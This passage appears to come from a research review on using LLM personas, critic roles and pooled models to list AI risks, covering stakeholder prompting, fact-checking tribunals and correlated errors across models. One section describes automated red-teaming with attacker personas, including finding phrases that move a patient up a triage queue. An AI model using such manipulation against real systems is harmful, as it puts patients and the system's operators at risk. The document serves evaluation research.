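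But the conflict rates don't show that the stakeholders disagree. Suppose the tool selects a given risk for any paraphrase with a probability of 0.9, whoever the stakeholder is. The chance that it selects the risk for all six of a stakeholder's paraphrases is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. All nine stakeholders would then get the same label less than 1 percent of the time, so the method would nearly always report a conflict.

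The same rule can also hide differences. If the tool selects a risk for only one of the 54 paraphrases, the risk goes on the list but may not be counted for any stakeholder, which the researchers treat as agreement. That could be why the medical assistant, with the longest list, has the lowest conflict rate. Yadav and colleagues didn't include a description without a stakeholder, so their results can't show what the stakeholders added. One control would be to paraphrase the plain description 54 times, split the paraphrases into nine groups, and see how often those groups conflict.

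### What stakeholder roles add

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) come closest to a direct test of stakeholder roles. They simulated the stakeholders of an AI companion chatbot, let them communicate through a network, and ranked each risk by the network position of the stakeholder who raised it. The ranking that worked best used betweenness centrality, which is high for a stakeholder who often lies on the shortest path between two others, and so connects groups that otherwise have little contact.

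On a five-point scale, these risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model's brainstorm, and they were no less plausible or severe. The stakeholders, the network and the ranking together produced this large difference. The risks scored only 0.5 points higher than those from several agents brainstorming without the network. This suggests that using several agents alone accounts for about 0.6 points, and the network and ranking for much of the rest.

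A novelty rating also doesn't measure how many distinct risks a method found. If someone ranked a hundred risks from a plain prompt by novelty, the top ten might be unusual too.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their list helps people think of further risks. They divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams, each of which started with a list of risks and traced their consequences. Some teams started with risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in workshops, and others with risks from the simulated stakeholders. The teams with the simulated stakeholders' list identified more risks, especially systemic ones and ones that arise from how people interact with the chatbot.

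This is good evidence that the list is a useful starting point, and it measures something that matters in practice. But the competing list came from people, so a list from a plain prompt might have helped the teams just as much.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried stakeholder personas in a live discussion. Nineteen undergraduates met for a three-day assembly on how to make their campus more sustainable. They had volunteered, most already cared about the subject, and the group included no staff or faculty, so it obviously lacked perspectives that personas could supply.

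The students spent half an hour in groups of four or five drafting questions for an expert panel. GPT-4o then read a transcript of each group's discussion and invented three people whose views were missing, often including a local business owner or a building maintenance worker. The students chose one of these personas, and a facilitator brought up what that persona disagreed with and found missing. The facilitator could also have the model write a question for the panel from the persona's point of view.

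The students rated the tool 6.16 on average, presumably out of 7, for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, but only 5.42 for the usefulness of its questions. Two groups adopted questions closely resembling ones the personas had raised, about what the university's policies would cost small businesses. They left out most of the other persona questions, and some students found them too general or already had them on their list. This may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the model to keep the questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the persona's background.

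Fulay and Roy state that they ran no controlled experiment, and they didn't ask real business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well. One student suggested that the tool should stop presenting full characters and just "bring up missing points". That would make a good baseline, since a plain prompt with the same transcript, asking what the students had overlooked, might also have produced the point about small businesses.

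In *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), a model proposed the stakeholders and wrote the scenarios, but people did most of the judging. The 40 scenarios combined two uses of AI (diagnosing disease and hiring), five types of bias and four stakeholders. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students, mostly in computer science, each read two scenarios and selected up to two harms per question from a fixed list. GPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario.

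For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common answer, or tied for most common, under every type of bias, with 47 to 80 percent choosing it. For marginalized groups of patients, the most common answer was usually stereotyping, partly because the questions about groups had their own list of harms. The statistical tests compared types of bias for the same stakeholder, not different stakeholders, so they don't show how much the choice of stakeholder matters. The study also had no condition without stakeholders.

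When people must choose from a fixed list of harms, they can only report an unexpected harm under the nearest available label. For four of the five biases, at least half of the respondents said that a faulty diagnosis system would harm the health and well-being of the healthcare institution. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the institution's reputation, which the list didn't include. The IBM pipeline has the same limitation, since its stakeholders can only choose from the catalogue.

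Merging answers can also remove points that only a minority raised. The main table in *ECHO* keeps only the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half. Sixteen percent of respondents thought patients would face extra work if a hospital used the system in a setting it wasn't designed for. The rule dropped this harm, and it returned only because a later test found that respondents had chosen it unusually often for that type of bias. *ECHO* also includes the full counts, which are more useful to someone who wants coverage.

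### Who chooses the stakeholders?

Stakeholder prompting can only raise the concerns of people on the list, so omissions can enter before the model has named a single risk. Yadav and colleagues and Tantalaki and colleagues both used OpenAI models to draw up stakeholders for a medical diagnosis system, and the two lists have little in common:

| *Who Sees the Risk?* | *ECHO* |
|---|---|
| Surgeons, primary care physicians, radiologists, nurses | – |
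| Patients who need surgery, have chronic conditions or have acute injuries | Patients, marginalized groups of patients |
| Family members | – |
| Healthcare administrators | Healthcare institution |
| – | Developer |

One list has four kinds of clinician but nobody who builds the software, and the other has a developer but no clinicians. Neither includes insurers, regulators or ambulance crews.

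These gaps come partly from the researchers' choices. The IBM prompt required exactly three stakeholders of each kind, however many there might be. In *ECHO*, the model generated many roles, which the researchers cut to four after a pilot study and for practical reasons. Fulay and Roy's prompt was more helpful because it suggested looking beyond the university and required at least one persona with little interest in sustainability. Without that requirement, the model might well have produced three personas who shared the students' enthusiasm.

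Zhou and colleagues try to fill the gaps by snowballing. They start with five standard roles (developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators) or with a longer list based on the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. For each role, they ask the model who else is significantly affected by the system or has influence over it. They add the new roles and repeat the question for those until no more appear or they reach a set number of rounds.

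For the triage software, a nurse might point to an ambulance dispatcher, and the dispatcher to care-home staff who call ambulances for residents. A single request for "the main stakeholders" might miss the care-home staff. Snowballing also makes the search depend less on the user's first guess.

But the same model answers in every round, so it won't add undocumented migrants if it doesn't associate them with nurses, dispatchers or anyone else on the list. The method also merges two roles when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, the method could merge "patients who arrive by ambulance" with "patients", which would remove the kind of stakeholder that snowballing had found.

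### What an expert role can change

Telling a model that it is an expert doesn't reliably make its answers more accurate. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" for *Prompting Science Report 4*, published by Wharton's Generative AI Labs. The tests covered six models and graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Assigning expertise in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and assigning a persona with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did.

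It makes sense that weak personas can do harm while expert ones do little good. If the model's probabilities were all consistent with each other, which training doesn't guarantee, Bayes' rule would give:

P(answer | question, persona) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(persona | question, answer)

The last factor is how strongly an answer suggests that this persona gave it. In a multiple-choice physics question, the wrong options also sound like physics, so a physicist may fit every option about equally well, which would leave their ranking unchanged. A toddler fits a wrong answer better than a right one, so that persona makes mistakes more likely.

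The expert persona could still help if the model associated physicists specifically with correct answers. To do that, the model would need some internal indication of which answers are correct, and a model tuned to be helpful presumably uses most of that information already.

The same formula gives a more encouraging result for an open list of risks. Suppose the plain prompt names a network failure 20 percent of the time and a painless heart attack in a diabetic patient 2 percent of the time. If the heart attack fits a cardiologist persona twenty times better than the network failure does, the odds of naming the heart attack rather than the network failure rise from 1:10 to 2:1. The persona adds no knowledge, because the model already learned about such heart attacks in training, but it shifts the emphasis enough for a reader who stops after ten risks to see this one.

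The tests by Basil and colleagues measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so they don't show whether expert roles help a model cover more points. The evidence on coverage is mixed. The founder personas widened the range of fitness products, but the doctor persona in the small study by Straub and colleagues narrowed the range of themes.

Basil and colleagues recommend task-specific instructions instead of personas. For the triage software, that could mean asking directly, without a cardiologist persona, which emergencies cause no pain. But the user would have to suspect already that painless emergencies are a problem. The user also has to supply any knowledge the model lacks, for example by including the hospital's incident reports in the prompt.

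### Adversaries and the faults they find

In red-teaming, people or models try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem before release. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated version that rewrites a set of test prompts from the viewpoint of different personas. Some are red-teaming experts, each with an occupation, professional background and habits, and others are ordinary users. The developer can choose a persona or have the model generate one. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) adds an interactive tool that lets developers and policymakers do the same.

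Ordinary users are worth including because many faults appear without an attacker. A frightened patient who mixes two languages when describing his symptoms may reveal more about triage software than a professional tester would.

A fair test of such a method would count distinct faults rather than varied prompts, treating faults with the same cause as one. Fifty quite different patient personas could all expose the same fault, such as the software ignoring everything after the first symptom. The success rate can even be high when variety is low, if the personas keep exposing a weakness that was already found.

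Zhou and colleagues argue that automated red-teaming often misses harms that arise between people because it depends on threats defined in advance. With a triage tool, an attacker persona might find the phrases that move a patient up the queue, but it's less likely to mention nurses who gradually stop questioning the tool's score.

### Roles, repetition or a larger model?

The most detailed evidence on a critic role comes from fact-checking. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compares different procedures on the same 300 claims with the same evidence. Each claim came with at least eight passages, some relevant and others written for different claims. No procedure could look anything up, so a role could contribute judgement but no new information.

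The simplest procedure, the judge, is one call to a model that labels the claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The vote of five runs the judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes the majority answer.

The Tribunal divides the work among roles. An Advocate quotes passages for or against the claim. A Challenger, which isn't shown the Advocate's reply, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, and an Auditor judges what each one establishes without being told which side it is meant to support. The program then derives a verdict from the quotations that passed, or abstains if none did. The researchers also combined the Tribunal with the judge, using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the judge's when it didn't.

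The main results are below. "9B" means a model with 9 billion parameters. The cost of each combined procedure is the sum of the costs of its parts.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen 9B | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Judge, Qwen 27B | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Judge, Gemma 31B | 157 | 3,909 | 59 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
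| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 16,709 | 299 |
| 9B judge, replaced by 9B Tribunal | 195 | 20,998 | 157 |
| 27B judge, replaced by Tribunal with 9B Auditor | 186 | 20,334 | 259 |

This is close to an equal-budget comparison, though it measures accuracy instead of the number of points raised. On its own, the 9B Tribunal used nearly as many tokens as the vote of five and got 32 fewer claims right. Most of the loss came from abstaining. The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the judge had been right on 63 of those. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the judge's verdicts of supported, refuted or conflicting.

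As a replacement, the Tribunal did about as well as the vote, adding 3.0 percentage points to the 9B judge (95 percent interval 0.0 to 6.0) compared with 3.3 for the vote (0.3 to 6.7). Neither gain is large, given that reordering the passages changed whether the answer was right on 8 percent of the claims.

The larger models did worse because they more often declined to give a verdict. One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the sentencing without naming them. The 9B judge accepted the claim, but the 27B and Gemma judges found the evidence insufficient because the names were missing. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models arguably lost points for following it more closely. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt with the 9B model. For both reasons, this result doesn't show that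 small models are better fact-checkers in general.

The choice of Auditor affected the outcome far more than the choice of Advocate or Challenger. Two Tribunals with the same Auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 percent of the claims, whichever models proposed the quotations as Advocate and Challenger. Tribunals with the same Advocate and Challenger but Auditors of different sizes reached the same outcome on only 72 to 75 percent.

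One comparison comes close to measuring what a different critic adds. With Qwen 27B as both Advocate and Challenger and Gemma as the Auditor, the Tribunal produced 343 findings, of which 198 passed the audit. When Nemotron, a model from another family, replaced Qwen as the Challenger, the Tribunal produced 531, of which 253 passed. Correct verdicts fell from 164 to 161, and 95 percent of the hearings ended the same way. Someone collecting objections would have had 55 more that passed the audit, though the researchers didn't count how many repeated a point already made.

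Passing the audit doesn't guarantee that a point is valid either. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, the 9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One of those claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both the Advocate and the Challenger quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, and the Auditor agreed that it refuted the claim. The same model played all three roles, so their agreement was a poor check.

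### When a second stage helps

Pavlíček and colleagues also examined whether the Tribunal helped more when its mistakes differed from the judge's. They measured this by error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of claims that two procedures both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. If each procedure is right 80 percent of the time, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If observed agreement is 0.84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means that their mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they make mistakes on the same claims.

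| Judge | Advocate and Challenger | Auditor | Error consistency | Gain from replacement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B, Nemotron 30B | Gemma 31B | 0.49 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 10.0 |

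The gain was largest where the errors differed most and smallest where they were most alike. An Auditor from another model family didn't make the errors more independent, but a smaller one from the same family did.

The researchers call the pattern "an observation and not a law", and the evidence may be too weak to support even that. The 27B judge had 144 wrong answers to correct and the 9B judge only 114, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Among the four rows for the 27B judge, the gain stays at about 7 points while error consistency ranges from 0.43 to 0.54. The pattern for that judge depends on a single pairing. That pairing raised the 27B judge to only 186 correct answers, which the 9B judge reached alone in less than a fifth of the time.

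Replacing the judge's verdicts with the Tribunal's also improves accuracy only if the Tribunal is right more often on the claims it decides. In the best pairing, the Tribunal reached a verdict on 156 claims and was right on 126 of them, while the judge was right on 96. Those 30 additional correct verdicts account for the entire gain of 10 points. Had both been right equally often, the new mistakes would have cancelled out the corrections, however different their errors were.

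A list of risks doesn't have this problem, because no answer has to replace another. If a nurse persona lists the patient who gets worse in the waiting room but misses the leaked records, and an attacker persona does the reverse, the merged list contains both risks. Personas that miss different risks therefore improve the list, as long as the points they raise are valid. Someone still has to check those points, and that person may affect the result as much as the Auditor did. A reviewer who deletes every risk that seems far-fetched could easily reduce the list to what the plain prompt would have given.

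## How alike are the answers and errors of different models?

Models from different developers often give similar answers to open questions, and when they get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Their answers are still less alike than those from repeated runs of one model. It's hard to say how much less, because several common measures of similarity would give a high score even to models that had nothing in common.

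### Answers to open questions

The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers put 100 questions from Infinity-Chat to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of them in detail. The questions came from real chatbot users and included requests for mottos and product descriptions. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

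When one model answered one question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models sometimes made hardly any difference. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American developer, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

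For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different questions and so share no topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* offers a stricter comparison. It sorted answers from 43 of the original models by idea, then compared answers to the same question that gave different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the sorting method. The least similar pairs of models, at 0.71, are therefore about as similar as two answers with different ideas usually are.

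Some of the sameness remains under this comparison. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, and the original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often. But those pairs came from repeated runs of one model, so the gap is evidence that each model repeats itself, not that different models agree.

Counting ideas shows more clearly how alike the answers are. When models were asked to write a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* used a language model to label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from the 43 models. The label was a river for 90.2 percent of them and weaving for only 3.3 percent. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, the share comparing time to a river was 80.5 percent.

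This corrects the description of two clusters but hardly makes the models look more varied. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics the critics tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study includes human answers to the same request, so people might choose the river almost as often.

For someone who wants a wide range of answers, the rare comparisons matter more than the common one to a river. Together, the 43 models produced 144 different comparisons, or 78 excluding one model that answered with brainstormed lists. The critics didn't test whether every model produces the same rare comparisons, so it is unclear whether a second model adds anything that another fifty runs of the first would not.

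Jiang and colleagues have one measure of how much the models' answers mix. For each question, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted the models that had written them. The average was about 8 models. The count would be 1 if each model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on the model. By this measure, the models are clearly alike but still distinguishable.

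### The same wrong answers

Errors are easier to compare than ideas because there is an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third dataset, they had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

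When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Part of the excess is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who got the same questions wrong would presumably favour those options too.

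Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different factors increase two models' agreement on wrong answers. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information.

More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, the estimates imply that two models of average accuracy agree on 60 percent of their joint errors, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74 percent. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore agree more than two mediocre models from one company. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by only about 5 percentage points, less than sharing a developer did.

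A company name isn't always a good guide to a model's origins either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but a figure that high is hard to explain without one.

They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the agreement between rankings is legitimate, because some applicants fit the job less well, but when one model underrates an applicant, another model may not correct the mistake.

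Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran the closest test on 2026 models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models which of two answers was better and checked the verdicts against reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92 percent of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

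Five small open models were right on only 66 percent of the same pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Sharing a developer made little difference among the leading commercial models. The average correlation was 0.40 between three Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. The fact-checking study also found that using an Auditor from another family did not increase independence. But the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

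Different models' errors are less correlated than those one model makes when asked the same question repeatedly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single strong model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. On competition mathematics, the correlation between different models was higher, at 0.59.

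### How many independent models is that worth?

If someone averages the models' answers, the correlation determines how much of the error cancels out. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation r. The variance of the average error adds up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(average error) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

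The average of k independent models would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent models:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), n models are equivalent to n independent ones, and if the errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1), they are equivalent to one. As n grows, the equivalent number of independent models, k, approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

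In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.771, which made the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models (3 / 2.542). Spiro says individual human forecasters usually have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three of them would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. The three judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

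The forecasting figure of 0.771 probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If one model always forecast 50 percent and another always forecast 60, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither model's forecasts varied with the question. Some of the measured correlation therefore comes from unpredictability that no forecaster could have avoided.

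The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error of 0.084 is a rough upper limit on the unavoidable part of the models' error. The models' own mean squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, subtracting it from the models' variances and covariances leaves a correlation of about 0.53, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The crowd may also have seen news that the models lacked, in which case some of the remaining correlation comes from the models' shared ignorance of recent events.

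Kim and colleagues' CV ratings have the same problem, because each error is the model's rating minus a person's. If that person has an unusual opinion of a CV, every model appears to make the same mistake.

The formula assumes equal variances and a simple average, and it covers only the part of the error that varies from question to question. All three forecasting models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points, however low their correlation.

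It also doesn't apply to lists of ideas, because a list has no errors to average out.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that different models' failures only partly overlap. Five chatbots from late 2025 each got 45 to 63 percent of 500 everyday calculations right. The correlations between their failures ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65, and the researchers describe the models as partly complementary. But by the formula, five models with correlations in that range are equivalent to only 1.4 to 1.9 independent ones.

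More encouragingly, models that fail the same question can give different wrong answers. In one task, models had to calculate what $50,000 grows to in 18 months at 5 percent interest, compounded weekly. Gemini and Grok gave the correct $53,892.27, while ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three different wrong amounts. A correlation between failures counts those three as failing together, but anyone who compared the answers would have seen that they disagreed. Multiple-choice tests leave much less room for such disagreement.

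The scoring was also strict, and DeepSeek's answer counted as a failure even though it was less than two dollars off. The answer key and the required rounding both came from the online calculators of Omni Calculator, which employs four of the seven researchers. Some of the shared failures may therefore only be differences in precision.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them err independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the number of wrong models on each question is always odd, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, but if it is always even, they are never all wrong.

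For coverage, this joint failure matters more than the correlation. Its closest equivalent in the triage example is a risk that no model lists.

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition-mathematics questions (5.2 percent), so any method that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 94.8 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on only 2.1 percent of the questions. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90 percent interval 1.7 to 3.4).

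The format of the questions made a large difference to how often all the models were wrong together. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and had models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions.

Lucky guesses probably explain much of that. If 52 models all guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would get a question wrong is about one in three million. With fewer models, that chance is higher. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested only four models on 46 GPQA questions, and all four were wrong on six. A request for risks has no options to guess from, so the free-response result is the better guide to such requests.

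The counts are small, and a wrong answer key or a grading error would make every model look wrong on the same question. Chen found that an earlier grading program had misjudged Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points, then regraded all the answers. Five language models graded the free-response answers, and they may also share errors.

### Why do different models err alike?

Models may make similar mistakes because they learn from much the same public text, or because developers train them on other models' answers or tune them to similar preferences. Flawed answer keys can also make models look more alike than they are.

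Errors in the answer key can make models' mistakes look correlated. When the key is wrong, good models tend to give the true answer and are all marked wrong. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from such questions. Suppose that two models make independent mistakes on questions with two options, and that 5 percent of the key is wrong. If each model scores 92 percent against this key, their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.02 if each scores 63 percent.

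Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 for the three leading judges on RewardBench, which were right 92 percent of the time. A modest number of wrong labels could therefore account for the whole result. The researchers tested for label errors by reversing 1 to 10 percent of the labels at random, and the average correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used their small open judges, whose accuracy was about 63 percent, so little change was to be expected.

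Flawed labels are a less convincing explanation for the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers the safety of answers. The same three judges were right on only 71 percent of its pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels alone could produce these results only if about 24 percent of the labels were wrong. That is a high rate for careless mistakes, but the three judges could share a standard of safety that differs from the human raters' on that many pairs.

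The same effect could also explain some of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers. Researchers could measure how much by having experts recheck the answer key on questions where the best models agree with each other but not with the key.

There is only limited evidence that models give similar answers because they were trained on the same text. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas between the models' bias and the bias of human forecasts from before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned the bias from people. With only five subject areas, the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and for later questions the correlation was −0.28. The metaphor of time as a river would fit the same explanation, since a model trained on human writing would encounter it often.

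Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may give similar answers because they share data sources or were trained on synthetic text (text written by models), but they didn't test either explanation. The second is plausible given the earlier finding that Olmo 3 lost much of its diversity while imitating two teacher models. If several developers used the same teachers, their models would probably become more alike too. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

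Hossain and colleagues tested preference training directly by training three small open models further on preferred answers and comparing their errors before and after. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 preference pairs and barely changed the models' accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of the much longer training behind commercial chatbots.

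Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failure from differences in how models produce their text. They had no records of how developers made the models, so they inferred those differences by compressing the models' answers. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

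NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is close to 0 when y repeats the patterns in x, because compressing both together takes little more space than compressing one, and close to 1 when they share no patterns. Tieman and Markou also randomly shuffled each text and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could explain. The remainder reflects the order of the text and not just how often each character appears.

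They calculated this for 38 models on 100 Infinity-Chat questions, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with more distant patterns shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

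That link is consistent but weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in ranks. Perhaps more usefully, similarity of meaning, which *Artificial Hivemind* measures, had no clear link with shared failure once Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy alone (−0.019). The similarity of two models' answers to open questions therefore isn't a reliable guide to whether they make the same mistakes or can safely check each other.

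The compression measure doesn't identify a cause, though. It could pick up favourite phrases or a habit of using bullet points, which any of the three kinds of training could have produced. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. For example, they could train models with the same design on separate collections of text, or check whether base models from different developers make the same mistakes before any preference training.

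## What does pooling several models add over asking one model again?

Pooling several models produces a slightly more varied list of ideas than the best single model does. If the models vote on one answer instead, the result is usually less accurate than the strongest model's answer. Whether an ensemble looks better than asking one model again also depends on how that model is asked, because some ways of asking again work far better than others.

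### Keeping, voting and merging

Suppose five models each list risks for the triage software, and only one mentions patients who arrive by ambulance. A union keeps every point, so the ambulance patients stay on the list. A majority vote keeps only the points that at least three models raised, so it drops the point about ambulance patients. In a merge, another model reads all five lists and writes one text. Whether that text mentions ambulance patients depends on how long it can be and whether the merging model treats a point missing from four lists as minor.

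If each of the five models independently has a 20 percent chance of raising a risk, the union of their answers includes it 67 percent of the time and a majority vote includes it 6 percent of the time. If each model has a 70 percent chance, the union includes the risk 99.8 percent of the time and the vote 84 percent. The vote therefore returns mostly what a single plain run would have given. The union includes more of the less common risks, but it also includes a false risk 67 percent of the time if each model has a 20 percent chance of raising it, so a reviewer needs to check the union.

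Merging is the hardest of the three to assess, because the result also depends on the model that does the merging. A merged text may be better only because that model had several drafts to work from. To test whether using *different* models helps, researchers have to keep the merging step fixed and compare drafts from several models with the same number of drafts from one strong model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) centres on this comparison. To measure coverage, researchers would also have to count how many of the minority points in the drafts reach the final text, because a quality rating doesn't show this.

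### Many methods on one task

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling with most of the alternatives on a single task, generating ideas for a physical product that college students could buy for less than $50. The human baseline was a set of ideas from 50 MBA students who did the same task in 2021, before chatbots were common.

For most conditions, the researchers generated 2,000 ideas in 20 batches and drew 100 at random. They measured diversity as the mean pairwise cosine distance between embeddings, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

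| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, random student personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, new solutions to students' problems | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, random design constraints | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o, draft-then-revise prompt | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
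| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, ideas made bolder twice | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
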